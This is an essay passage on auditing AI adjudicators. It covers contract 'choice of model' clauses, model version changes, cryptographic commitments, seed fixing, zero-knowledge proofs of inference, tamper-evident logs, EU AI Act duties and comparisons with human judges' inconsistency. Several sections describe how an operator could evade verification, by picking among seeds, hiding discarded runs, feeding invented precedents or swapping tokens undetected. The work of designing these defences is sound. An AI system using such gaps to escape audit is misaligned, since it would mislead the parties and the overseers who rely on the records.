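Arbel and Hoffman propose "choice of model" clauses, in which parties would agree in advance on the model, harness and method of questioning to use in interpreting their contract when the contract does not address a point. Their sample clause refers to a stated version "or any successor".

Arbel and Hoffman argue that when a contract names a model without a version, courts should read the clause to include later versions, as they often do with technical standards. In *Constellation Power Source v. Select Energy* (2006), a federal court held that a contract's reference to industry rules covered later revisions because the parties knew that revisions would come. Kenneth Adams, in his manual on contract drafting, instead ties such references to the version in force at signing. Under Arbel and Hoffman's rule, parties who want only that version must say so in the contract.

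Their rule is practical, since a clause tied to a withdrawn model would be useless. But it fits poorly with their expectation that parties will run a draft contract through the chosen model before signing, see how it would fill each gap, and sometimes leave a gap open because they like the answer. If a successor model gives a different answer, the parties lose the term they thought they had accepted. Both sides can at least read a revised industry standard and object to it, but they can discover a new model's answers only by testing it.

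A long contract can outlast the frozen model version it names. If a five-year supply agreement named a commercial snapshot at signing, the agreement would probably still have more than three years to run when the snapshot was withdrawn. The parties could instead name an open-weight file and keep copies, or name a commercial snapshot and a fallback, such as a human arbitrator or a successor model that gives the same answers on an agreed set of test questions.

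Arbel and Hoffman designed these clauses for evidence that a human judge would weigh, and they do not recommend that judges or arbitrators use models to draft decisions. The choice of model version matters more in an agreement to use an AI arbitrator, because a new version could change who wins.

### Freezing a model or replacing it

Two tenants with the same facts should get the same result whether they file in May or July, which is a reason to keep one model. But if the institution learns in June that the model wrongly favours landlords, keeping it means repeating a known error in later cases. Consistency does not justify that, and on Kim's reading *Ricci* does not forbid changing the model.

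Much of the conflict disappears if the institution keeps the old model for audits and uses the new one for decisions. Anyone who challenges a May ruling can test the system that made it, and tenants with July cases get the better model. The institution still needs a rule for pending cases. Assigning each case a model by its filing date, and keeping that model until the case ends, would stop staff from picking whichever model suited a particular party. Tenants who lost under the faulty model should be able to ask for a rehearing under the new one, because rerunning the old model would repeat the fault.

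The newer model may not be better, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Before switching, an institution could run both models on the same incoming cases for a few weeks and have a person decide the cases where their outputs differ. Running a long file once through each model would cost about $5 in total if both were priced like Fable 5.2. With a closed model, the institution has to finish the comparison before the provider withdraws the old version.

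## Logs and cryptographic proofs of how a decision was made

Once a provider withdraws a model, an auditor may be unable to rerun its old decisions. Even while the model is available, the operator may refuse access or want to keep the model's instructions secret. A good record can still show which system decided a case and what text it received. Cryptography can stop the operator from altering that record later, or from producing several results and keeping the one it likes.

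### Redesigning a visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues explain the main tools by redesigning the diversity visa lottery, through which the US State Department grants permanent residence to 50,000 immigrants a year. The software puts the applicants from each region in random order, and officials screen those at the top of each list. Some applicants suspect that the government favours certain people. The department cannot easily prove them wrong, because the applications are private. The software also appears to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would pick different winners.

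In the redesign, the department starts with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It puts its software and a secret key through a formula that produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string in the *Federal Register* well before the lottery. The string reveals nothing about the software. If a court later orders the department to hand over the software and the key, anyone can put them through the same formula and check that the string matches. Finding different software that gives the same string is practically impossible, so the department cannot swap in another version after seeing who applied. It commits to the applications in the same way.

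The department can still refuse to reveal what it committed to, and it might lose the key or commit to meaningless data. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could then assume the worst about the contents, much as American courts may do when a party destroys electronic evidence.

The department then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Here, the proof shows that running the committed software on the committed applications gives the committed results. Anyone can check it without seeing the applications. If the commitment to the software is the same string in every decision, outsiders also know that everyone faced the same rule.

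The draw still needs protection, because whoever chooses the seed from which software computes its random numbers can choose the winners. Using one seed does make the draw repeatable. Kroll and colleagues want the seed to combine numbers from several sources, such as a public ceremony, the applicants' own forms, and a secret number that the department committed to in advance. They mention an employee of an American lottery association who installed software on the machine that drew the lottery numbers and used what he learned to buy winning tickets.

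Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the scheme. The department could add invented applicants to the pool and, if one of them won, give the visa to anyone it chose. Ruling this out takes further techniques developed for electronic voting.

### Fixing the seed before the verdict

An institution could adapt this scheme to an AI adjudicator as follows:

1. Before it accepts any cases, the operator publishes commitments to the weights, the prompt template, the settings, the harness and a secret random number.
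2. When the parties have finished their submissions, a registry that the operator does not control numbers the case and stores a commitment to the file.
3. Each party commits to a random number of its own, and the parties then reveal their numbers together.
4. The operator computes the seed from its secret number, the parties' numbers and the case number, and runs the model.
5. The operator publishes a commitment to the full output. If someone challenges the decision, it opens the commitments for an auditor or proves that they fit together.

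Without such a scheme, an operator could try several seeds and keep the verdict it liked. The scheme doesn't stop the operator from trying seeds in private, but only one seed matches the published commitments, so an auditor would reject a decision made with any other.

This protection depends on the seed producing the same text every time. With ordinary server software, rounding can change the text from run to run, so the operator could rerun the model with the correct seed until it got the verdict it wanted. The institution therefore needs deterministic inference as well as a committed seed.

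The file also has to close before anyone can compute the seed. Otherwise the operator could reorder the exhibits or rephrase a summary until the known seed gave the preferred result. Kroll and colleagues describe a related trick, in which a decision-maker predicts the random numbers and rearranges the queue to give favoured people the good ones. Independent case numbers prevent this. They also make it harder to enter one dispute several times and report only one result, a tactic similar to the use of invented visa applicants.

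The rules should also cover crashes. If the operator could discard one result by claiming a technical fault and then draw a new seed, it could raise a favored party's chance of winning from 38% to 62%. A rerun should use the original seed, and the record should include the failed attempt.

A court that rents a commercial model does not have the model's weights, so it cannot commit to them. The provider would have to commit to the weights and then show that its servers used them for the case.

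### Proofs that a model produced the text

With an open-weight model, the operator can reveal the data it committed to and let an auditor rerun the case. A provider that keeps its weights secret needs a proof instead. Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Language models spend much of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. If an operator claims that multiplying tables A and B gives C, an auditor can pick a random column of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. This avoids multiplying A by B, and if C is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems use related methods for the whole model. They derive the random numbers from the operator's commitments, so the operator cannot tailor a false calculation to the check.

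Generating a proof is still slow in some systems. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports a proving time of 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, with only 16 tokens of text. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a proving time of 388 seconds with zkLLM, an older system, for one inference by a model with 7 billion parameters.

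Newer systems that run on GPUs handle far larger models and longer texts. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one such system and compares it with FlashProve, which Anthropic developed at about the same time.

| System | Model | Text length | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, on 32 processor threads | GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens | 6.5 seconds |
| Sable, on one GPU | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 0.023 seconds |
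| Sable, on one GPU | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 0.024 seconds |
| FlashProve, on one GPU | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters) | 1,024 tokens | 0.009 seconds |

The hardware differs between methods, so the table shows what is feasible but shouldn't be used to rank them. FlashProve's figure is an average over batches of 24 texts, and its model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters per token.

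Proving a text with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. A long case file would cost much more, because part of the work grows with the square of the length. Solberg estimates that this part is about half of the total work at 16,384 tokens. If the system could handle the 220,000 tokens of the long case priced earlier, the proof would take roughly 11 hours and cost about $27. That is affordable in a large commercial dispute, though Qwen2.5-32B is much weaker than the models a court would want to use.

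### How the proofs handle rounding

A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, which ordinary model arithmetic does not provide. Sable replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding step. On a standard set of texts, the two versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions, so they would soon write different decisions. On two other models, the whole-number version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. An institution that wanted these proofs would have to decide real cases with the whole-number version and run its bias tests on that version too.

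Sable suits the seed scheme well because its proof covers every token of the reply, including the random draws, and takes the seed from a number that the client supplies. But the proof is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so for now Sable is meant for open-weight models.

FlashProve keeps the model's weights secret, but Solberg notes that it does not check random sampling. By default, it proves only that a single token was the model's most likely next token. A court could use it to confirm which model was running, but an operator could still try several random seeds and keep the output they prefer.

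*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the whole-number substitute. The provider runs its normal software, and the proof checks a random sample of the calculations, allowing for small rounding differences. This is a sensible way to catch a provider that swaps in a cheaper model, because the swap would affect most of the calculations, but it does little to protect a verdict. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. Changing "tenant" to "landlord" takes one token, and a check of 105 tokens from a 20,000-token decision would find it about 0.5% of the time. Song says the system does not prevent small changes to the output or stop a provider from choosing among its own random values.

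Most adjudication systems also do more than run a model once. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing zero-knowledge systems for language models prove only a single inference. If an AI adjudicator searches for precedents, the operator could give it an invented case and then prove, correctly, that the model reached its verdict from that text. To prevent this, the commitments would have to cover the search index and the passages retrieved from it.

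### Tamper-evident logs

Institutions can keep much simpler records today. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a running log of what happens to a system, from the choice of model to its testing, release and later faults. The log also records human decisions, such as who approved a new version or waived a safeguard, and why. Companies often scatter this information across emails, configuration files and developers' tools. If a tenant complained about a ruling from May, an investigator could use the log to find which prompt template was in use at the time, who had approved it and what tests it had passed.

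Each log entry contains a digital fingerprint computed from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone edits entry 500, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. The editor could recompute every later fingerprint, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest also storing fingerprints with an outside timestamping service. They have published a small open-source program that adds this kind of log to common tools.

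This method protects entries after someone has written them. It cannot reveal an event that nobody logged, so an operator could run a case ten times, record one run, and still have an intact log. Ojewale and colleagues also caution that a log shows the order of events but does not prove that one caused another. If tenants began losing more often the week after a prompt changed, the log would record the change, but only a test could show whether it caused the additional losses.

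One recommendation for protecting privacy is to store cryptographic fingerprints (hashes) or summaries of users' messages where possible. A court needs more, because nobody can replay a decision from a fingerprint. It could keep the full texts under seal and put their fingerprints in the log.

### When the log is wrong

An untouched log can still be inaccurate, as Khatchadourian found in *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026). He re-examined 2,957 recorded runs in which language models handled invented financial cases. In one task, the models decided whether to escalate a suspicious transaction. In the other, they dealt with errors in company data. The logs had three faults that limited what he could check:

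- They recorded a temperature of zero for the Claude models, although the software had never sent a temperature and the provider's default applied.
- When the software could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in the last option on the list, and the log did not distinguish these defaults from real decisions.
- For cases where the decision had changed between runs, the software rewrote the logs and left the results of the model's searches and lookups blank.

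The last fault removed the evidence where an auditor would need it most, so nobody can now check whether the information those models retrieved supported their decisions. In a court system, the second fault could turn every unreadable answer into "claim dismissed", which would make the adjudicator look very consistent. A chain of fingerprints would not have caught the false temperature or the defaults, because both were already wrong when the software first wrote them.

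The logs also show that a matching verdict is a weak test of replay. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the data-error cases, but made the same series of lookups on only 26%. In one case about a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one included a call to refer the matter to a human. Two runs of an AI adjudicator could likewise reach the same verdict after consulting different precedents, and a party might be able to answer only one set.

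Taken together, these findings suggest what a record of an AI adjudicator's decision should contain:

| Item | What it lets an auditor do |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot, with a fingerprint of the weights if available | Identify the model that decided the case |
| The complete prompt, including hidden instructions | See what the model read, not just what the parties filed |
| Settings requested, sent and applied | Spot a setting that had no effect |
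| Harness version, search queries and retrieved passages | Replay the case without searching again |
| Seed, chip type and software versions | Attempt an exact replay |
| Every run, including failures and votes | Look for discarded results and recount a vote |
| Raw output and the verdict extracted from it | Separate rulings from software defaults |
| Human edits and approvals | See where a judge or arbitrator departed from the draft |

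Stored votes are useful even if the model is no longer available, because an auditor can reapply the voting rule to them, as with the three answers in *Anchor and Check*. The last row matters most for the American Arbitration Association's system, since the parties see only the final award.

### Recording why an institution accepted a result

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes controlling the point at which a model's work takes effect, while accepting that the work may differ each time. Before the run, the institution sets conditions that the result must meet and that the model cannot change. Afterwards, the institution stores the input, the model's steps, the outcome of each check and the accepted result. An auditor can then reconstruct why the institution accepted the result, even if nobody can generate the same text again.

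Their example is an AI asked to write a program that rejects invalid bank account numbers. In one run, the AI writes code that passes every check. In another, its code relies on an unapproved software library, so the system rejects it. In a third, it writes different code that also passes. The first and third programs behave the same in every respect that matters, so the company can use either.

A court could set conditions of this kind for a draft judgment, requiring that every cited case exists, that the draft addresses each claim, and that the damages do not exceed the amount claimed. But a judgment for the tenant and a judgment for the landlord could both pass. A check on legal quality would probably also have accepted both verdicts in each of the opposing pairs that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's expert read. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that another run may produce a different acceptable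 result, which is often harmless in software but can change who wins a lawsuit.

They recommend their method mainly for work that is easier to check than to produce. Where a result is hard to check and its effects are hard to reverse, as with many judgments, they call for human approval or no language model at all. The method is untested, even in software development.

### What the rules require

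The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. It treats similar uses in alternative dispute resolution the same way. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that regulators can verify, as Ojewale and colleagues put it, whether a system operated in line with its intended purpose. Providers and users must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short for legal disputes, and the court in *LaPaglia v. Valve* took longer just to dismiss the challenge. The Act also does not explicitly require a court's logs to include prompts, seeds or retrieved passages, so an institution could comply and still be unable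 to replay a case.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must state the accuracy in their instructions. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on such a system can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That would help a tenant who did not know that software had drafted the ruling against her, but it would not entitle her to have the system run again on her case.

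Under the original text of the EU AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems would begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as judging. An institution that waits for the deadline to start keeping logs will not have adequate records of the cases it decides before then.

California's court rules require less. Under Rule 10.430, adopted in 2025, any court that allows generative AI must have a policy on its use. The policy must ban staff from entering confidential information into public systems and require them to take reasonable steps to check the output. It must also require disclosure when a work released to the public consists entirely of AI output. The rule does not cover judges' adjudicative work, for which California has only a non-binding standard, and it does not require courts to keep prompts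 or settings. A judge in the Los Angeles pilot who edited a machine-drafted order would therefore have no duty under this rule to disclose the draft.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman propose stricter disclosure for a different situation, in which a party offers a model's reading of a contract as evidence. That party would have to disclose the model, its version, the prompt, any system instructions and the run settings, and describe the harness, including whether the model could search the web. Arbel and Hoffman want severe penalties for fabricated outputs, and they expect the rule largely to enforce itself, because the other side has the same contract and can run its own query.

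That check is weaker against an AI adjudicator because a losing party may not have access to the institution's model. The proposal should also require parties to disclose the number of attempts. A party could try 20 prompts, disclose only the last, and still report the model, version, prompt and settings accurately. Arbel and Hoffman would let the judge require tests of how the answer changes under other assumptions. Those tests would expose some of these cases, but requiring parties to disclose every query would be simpler.

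### Other words and other draws

Even a complete record with a perfect proof covers only one prompt and one random draw. A recorded verdict of "affirm" could have had a probability of 51% or 99%. Storing the model's probability for the final word does not distinguish these cases, because a sentence the model generated earlier may already have determined the verdict. The record also includes only the wording the court received, so it cannot show whether a tenant who lost would have won if her statement had described the same facts differently.

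Kroll and colleagues describe proofs about hypothetical cases. A lender's software could compute an applicant's credit score a second time with the gender reversed, and the proof could show that the score stayed the same. One extra calculation is enough for a fixed rule, but the operator of a language model would have to run the model many times and prove each run. At Sable's price, proving 299 runs of a 4,096-token case would cost about $19, so a court could ask for a proved tally of the outcomes in a short dispute. Testing other wordings would cost more, mainly because of the lawyers' time it would take.

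The institution can make these extra runs when it decides the case and store them with the verdict, or it can wait until somebody complains. If it waits and the provider withdraws the model in the meantime, it can no longer make them.

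## How human judges compare

An auditor who has one verdict and one set of reasons, and cannot run the case again, is in the same position as anyone reviewing a human judge. Whether software is easier to audit than a judge depends on what an auditor can learn about judges as well as on the faults of language models. Researchers have known for half a century that judges disagree with one another a great deal, but they know very little about how often the same judge would decide the same case differently a second time.

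### Fifty judges and the same defendants

In 1974, the federal trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ran an experiment on their own sentencing. Fifty judges each received up to 30 presentence reports, which probation officers write to tell the judge about a convicted defendant, and returned the sentences they would have imposed (Partridge and Eldridge, *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, 1974). Twenty of the reports came from real cases typical of the circuit, with names and dates changed.

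In the first case, which involved extortion and racketeering, the median sentence was 10 years in prison and a $50,000 fine. The most lenient judge gave three years, and the harshest gave 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Twelve judges gave 15 years or more and twelve gave eight years or less, so a few eccentric judges do not explain the spread. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison.

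In a case of postal embezzlement, between 24 and 36 of the 48 judges whose sentences the study ranked chose prison. Two of them picked at random would have disagreed about prison between 38% and 51% of the time, so an auditor who replayed the case before a second judge could not treat a different answer as a sign of misconduct.

The defendants existed only on paper, and Partridge and Eldridge accept that the judges probably took less care than they would in court. They doubt that this explains much of the disagreement, because it was about as wide among experienced judges on familiar offences. The experiment probably understated the disagreement in real cases, because every judge read the same report on a defendant. In practice, two probation officers may describe similar facts differently, a human counterpart of prompt sensitivity that the experiment did not measure.

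A Polish study addresses the objection about care. Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, used a judicial exam in which 232 candidates sentenced the same defendant from a file of over 100 pages. They had 390 minutes, and their career prospects depended on the result. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology reports that 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. At those rates, two randomly chosen candidates would choose the same type of sentence about 39% of the time. The candidates were at the start of their careers, but Partridge and Eldridge found no evidence that experience on the bench reduced disagreement.

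### Asylum decisions

Real decisions also differ widely between judges. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) compares judges in the same US immigration court, where the government says it assigns cases at random. With enough cases, each judge should receive a similar mix of strong and weak claims. In San Francisco, over the six years to September 2024, one judge denied 1.3% of asylum claims and another denied 91.6%. In New York, denial rates ranged from 3.2% to 92.6%.

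TRAC, a non-profit research project, includes only judges who decided at least 100 claims. If San Francisco's 50 judges had all had the same underlying denial rate and decided only 100 cases each, chance alone would typically have produced a gap of about 22 percentage points between the highest and lowest rates. The actual gap was 90 points. Some of that gap may arise because specialised dockets give certain judges a different mix of cases. But *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) found that an applicant's chances depended strongly on the judge's gender and earlier career.

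A judge's overall rate is still a poor guide to what she would do in a particular case. Partridge and Eldridge found that nearly all judges were harsher than their colleagues in some cases and milder in others. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes research across five legal settings that reached a similar result. Judges who favour a tough outcome in a given case are stricter on average, but individual judges often depart from this pattern. An applicant who lost before a judge with a 90% denial rate therefore cannot prove from the rate alone that a colleague would have granted the claim.

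### One judge deciding twice

All these figures describe disagreement between judges, whereas running a model again on the same prompt corresponds to one judge deciding the same case twice. Partridge and Eldridge exclude that kind of inconsistency from their definition of disparity and mention a sentence that depends on "the judge's mood" as a separate problem.

Their data could not have measured it anyway, because no judge sentenced the same defendant twice. If 25 of 50 judges choose prison, those 25 might always choose it in that case and the other 25 never. Or all 50 might be undecided, and each would choose prison on half the days she might have read the file. Both explanations fit the count equally well.

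The only way to separate them is to give the same judge the same file again. The Second Circuit experiment could have done something close to that, because its 20 typical cases were real and some participants had already sentenced the defendants. Partridge and Eldridge chose not to send a judge the report on a defendant he had sentenced, because he would have known things the report left out.

Memory also makes it hard to test a judge by giving her the same file twice. If she recognises it, she may repeat her earlier answer to be consistent, or change it because she has had time to reflect. Neither response shows how she would have ruled if she had first seen the file on a different day. A researcher could replace the names and wait a year, but by then the judge will have decided many other cases and the law may have changed. The new names also alter the wording, so the test would still combine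 several effects.

Horan explains in *Why different judges give dramatically different punishments* that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term "noise" includes differences between the same judge's decisions in the morning and the afternoon, or on different days of the week. If a court assigned thousands of cases at random across the day, a difference between morning and afternoon sentences would show that the hour matters on average, but not what sentence a particular defendant would have received at another hour.

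There is therefore no good human figure to compare with Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's finding that leading models changed their verdict on 11% to 50% of split appeals. The Second Circuit numbers measure disagreement among 50 judges, which corresponds to disagreement among different models rather than to one model changing its verdict. Disagreement among models can be just as wide. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions on whether a party should break a contract when a better opportunity comes along and it can compensate the other side. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The models were advising a party on one classic question, not judging a dispute, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary litigation.

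### Judges and models on the same cases

A few experiments have given judges and models the same materials. The first grew out of Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case. The file came in four versions, which paired either a more sympathetic or a less sympathetic defendant with a precedent that did or did not support the lower court's decision. The rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

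With only about 15 judges per defendant, that gap is uncertain by roughly 30 percentage points either way. Still, it shows that someone reading the opinions would have missed the factor with the larger effect. Auditors of judges therefore have the same grounds as auditors of models to run experiments instead of trusting stated reasons.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the design with GPT-4o and got the opposite pattern. Precedent strongly affected the model and sympathy did not. They tried several prompting techniques to make it act more like a human judge, and none worked. The model did resemble 91 students at elite US law schools, who followed the law and ignored sympathy when researchers gave them the same case, according to the Open Legal Blog Archive (2023).

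A second pair of experiments concerned a car accident. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes each and varied which law applied, whether it was a strict rule or a flexible standard, and which party deserved sympathy. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the outcome, and this time no evidence that sympathy did. The conflict with the earlier result is a reason not to generalise from either group of judges. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) then gave the accident case to GPT-5. Posner reported in his lecture that models applied the choice-of-law rules without a mistake, and that the human judges occasionally got the facts or the law wrong.

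*Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, following Klerman and Spamann, but acknowledges that a judge who departs from a flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows. Posner has a related doubt about the models' performance. The University of Chicago Law School reports that he noted that students also apply the law rigidly, then asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The experiments can show that a model follows the rule more closely than judges do, but not that it should.

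Sentencing raises the same problem, because nobody knows the correct sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Gazal-Ayal, Elyoseph and Solomon, 2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The prompts were a bare request, a request with examples, and a request to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. All the models came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did, and Gazal-Ayal and colleagues suggest that properly prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately.

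The finding about consistency is useful, but the inference from consistency to accuracy is weak. Suppose the judges' sentences in one case average eight years, with a standard deviation of three. If the sentences follow a bell curve, they differ from that average by about 2.4 years on average. A program that answered "ten years" without reading the file would be only two years away, so it would score better than the judges. A program whose answers barely vary does well on this measure if they are roughly near the judges' average, and with two cases it needs only two such answers. Hidden contract terms allow a firmer comparison because the answer is known. In *Generative Gap Filling*, the models beat the lawyers by 88% to 59%.

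The result on variation compares the spread of repeated answers from one model with the spread of answers from 123 different people, so it does not show that models are steadier than an individual judge. Testing that would require repeated answers from the same judge. The comparison is still fair for a defendant deciding which system he would rather face, since he doesn't know which judge he will draw.

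### What an auditor gains

The case for software rests on a test that nobody can run on a human judge. An auditor can submit the disputed file to the same model a thousand times, and no run affects later ones. The auditor can then tell a tenant who lost whether her chance of winning was, say, 48% or 3%. An asylum applicant who lost before a human judge can learn at most how often that judge denies claims, such as nine times in ten.

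Testing human judges takes far more effort than testing a model. The Second Circuit's judges each imposed roughly as many sentences for the experiment as they normally did in half a year. Together they returned 1,442 sentences, and no judge sentenced the same case twice. At the earlier estimate of $2.40 a run for a long file, an auditor could run a model 1,442 times on a single case for about $3,460.

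Models have the same advantage in counterfactual tests. The last ten files in the Second Circuit experiment came in two versions that differed in one feature, such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty or gone to trial. Since a judge who saw both versions would have noticed, Partridge and Eldridge sent each version to half the judges. With about 25 judges per version, such a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the imprisonment rate only if the difference is at least about 37 percentage points. With a model, the same system decides both versions, and about $6,000 is enough to detect a difference of five percentage points in one wording of one case.

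An institution can also act on what it finds. TRAC began publishing immigration judges' individual denial rates in 2006, so judges have long been able to compare themselves with their colleagues. In 2007, the rates in New York ran from 9.5% to 91.6%, a slightly narrower range than in 2024. TRAC says that the courts' effort to reduce disparities, which the attorney general urged, seemed to work while it lasted, but that such gains can fade when attention shifts. A court that finds a fault in its AI adjudicator can change the instructions or the model and measure the result within days.

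A judge's memory gets in the way of an audit, but it can also help the judge rule consistently. A judge who decided a similar eviction last month can remember it and treat the new tenant the same way. A model that starts each case afresh cannot do this unless the software running it supplies its earlier decisions.

### What an auditor loses

The most obvious objection is that an AI adjudicator's operator chooses the model, version and prompt for everyone. Random assignment of human judges can make outcomes depend heavily on luck, as the asylum figures show, but it stops either party and the court's managers from choosing who decides. If support for the same position can range from 4% to 100% across five models, an arbitration body could use its choice of model to shift thousands of outcomes towards its regular customers, while every individual decision remained consistent and well reasoned.

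A fault in an AI adjudicator can also affect more cases than the same fault in one human judge. Suppose that 50 judges share 10,000 cases equally and one of them wrongly ignores photographs of damp. Her mistake affects at most 200 cases, but if one model decides every case, the same fault could affect all 10,000. It may also be harder to notice, because TRAC can identify an unusual judge only by comparing her with colleagues who hear a similar mix of cases, and a court with a single adjudicator has no one to compare it with. The court could get a comparison by having a second model or a panel of people decide a random sample of the same cases.

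For the people affected, scattered errors by human judges are not obviously better than a fault that an AI adjudicator repeats across cases. A company that brings hundreds of evictions will face both severe and lenient judges and come out near the average, but a tenant with one case may get a severe one. The objection to a shared fault is stronger for the legal system as a whole, because a single mistake by a vendor can bias decisions across a whole area of law before anyone notices.

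Kleinberg and colleagues said that an auditor could change one fact and see whether the applicant would have succeeded. With a language model, the auditor gets only the probability of success before and after the change, which may not settle the question. The model therefore can't always give the definite answer they promised, but this weakens its advantage over human judges much less, because a human judge cannot supply even the probabilities.

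A more serious difficulty is that, in the systems now in use, a person makes the final decision. At the American Arbitration Association, the software drafts an award, and an arbitrator reads the draft and then issues his own. An auditor can rerun the software a thousand times to learn how often it drafts an award for the owner, but the arbitrator can't decide the same case afresh once he has read the file. To learn how far drafts sway arbitrators, auditors have to study groups of people, with small samples.

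In the Second Circuit experiment, Partridge and Eldridge found that sentence recommendations from a fictitious chief probation officer had very little influence on the judges, but they thought that recommendations from the judges' own probation officers might have a good deal. If the same is true of drafts from software, an experiment with an unfamiliar tool could badly underestimate the influence of one that an arbitrator has used and trusted for years. Adding a human reviewer may protect the parties, but it also makes the system harder to audit than the software alone.

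### Deciding by chance

Some people would object to chance in a verdict even if an auditor could measure it perfectly. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme quote a legal scholar who ranks deciding a case by coin toss "among the most serious forms of judicial misconduct". They give the example of James Shull, a Virginia judge who lost his post in 2007 over a coin toss in a custody case.

A model's verdict probability depends on the file, whereas a coin comes up heads half the time however strong one parent's case is. A party with a strong claim may win 99% of a model's runs, and chance then plays a smaller part than it probably does before many judges. The resemblance to Shull is close only when the runs split evenly, as Gemini 1.5's did in the Colorado case about criminal-justice records. The evidence in that file left the model at a tie, so a random draw decided the verdict.

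The cases also differ in intention. Shull knew that he was not deciding on the merits, whereas a judge whose bad morning tips a close case sincerely thinks she is, and nobody would remove her for it. A model has no intentions that a court could examine, so the fair comparison is with the operator. An operator that has never run a case twice is roughly in the position of the moody judge, although it could find out the truth for a few dollars. An operator that has seen the verdicts split ten–ten and issues whichever came first has done much the same as Shull, because it knows that chance decided the case.

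An institution can easily test how likely its model is to reach a given verdict in a case, which a judge cannot do for herself. This weakens the excuse that the randomness was unintended, and it seems reasonable to expect the institution to run the test when the stakes are high enough to justify it.

*Refugee Roulette* quotes Robert Jackson, then attorney general, telling Congress in 1940 that it was repugnant for a judgment to depend on the "purely fortuitous circumstance" of which judge heard the case. Courts still assign judges at random, partly because the alternative is to let somebody choose. One could defend a random seed in the same way, by comparing each possible run to a judge in a pool and the seed to the random assignment. The defence works only if the operator cannot pick the seed. Even then the analogy is incomplete, because a court cannot hold every trial before 50 judges to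 see how they would divide, but it can easily run a model 50 times. Much of the luck in human assignment is unavoidable, whereas an institution that relies on a single model run is accepting luck it could reduce.

Posner accepts that some cases could go either way, but he still prefers a person to settle them. In his lecture, he asked for a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it". A person can be questioned, criticised on appeal and, like Shull, removed. But people can have that argument only if they know a coin decided the case. A judge who tossed one in private and then wrote a sound opinion would be very hard to catch, and the opinions in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment gave no sign of what had influenced the judges. If an institution published the tally of its model's runs, the parties would at least know that their case could have gone either way.
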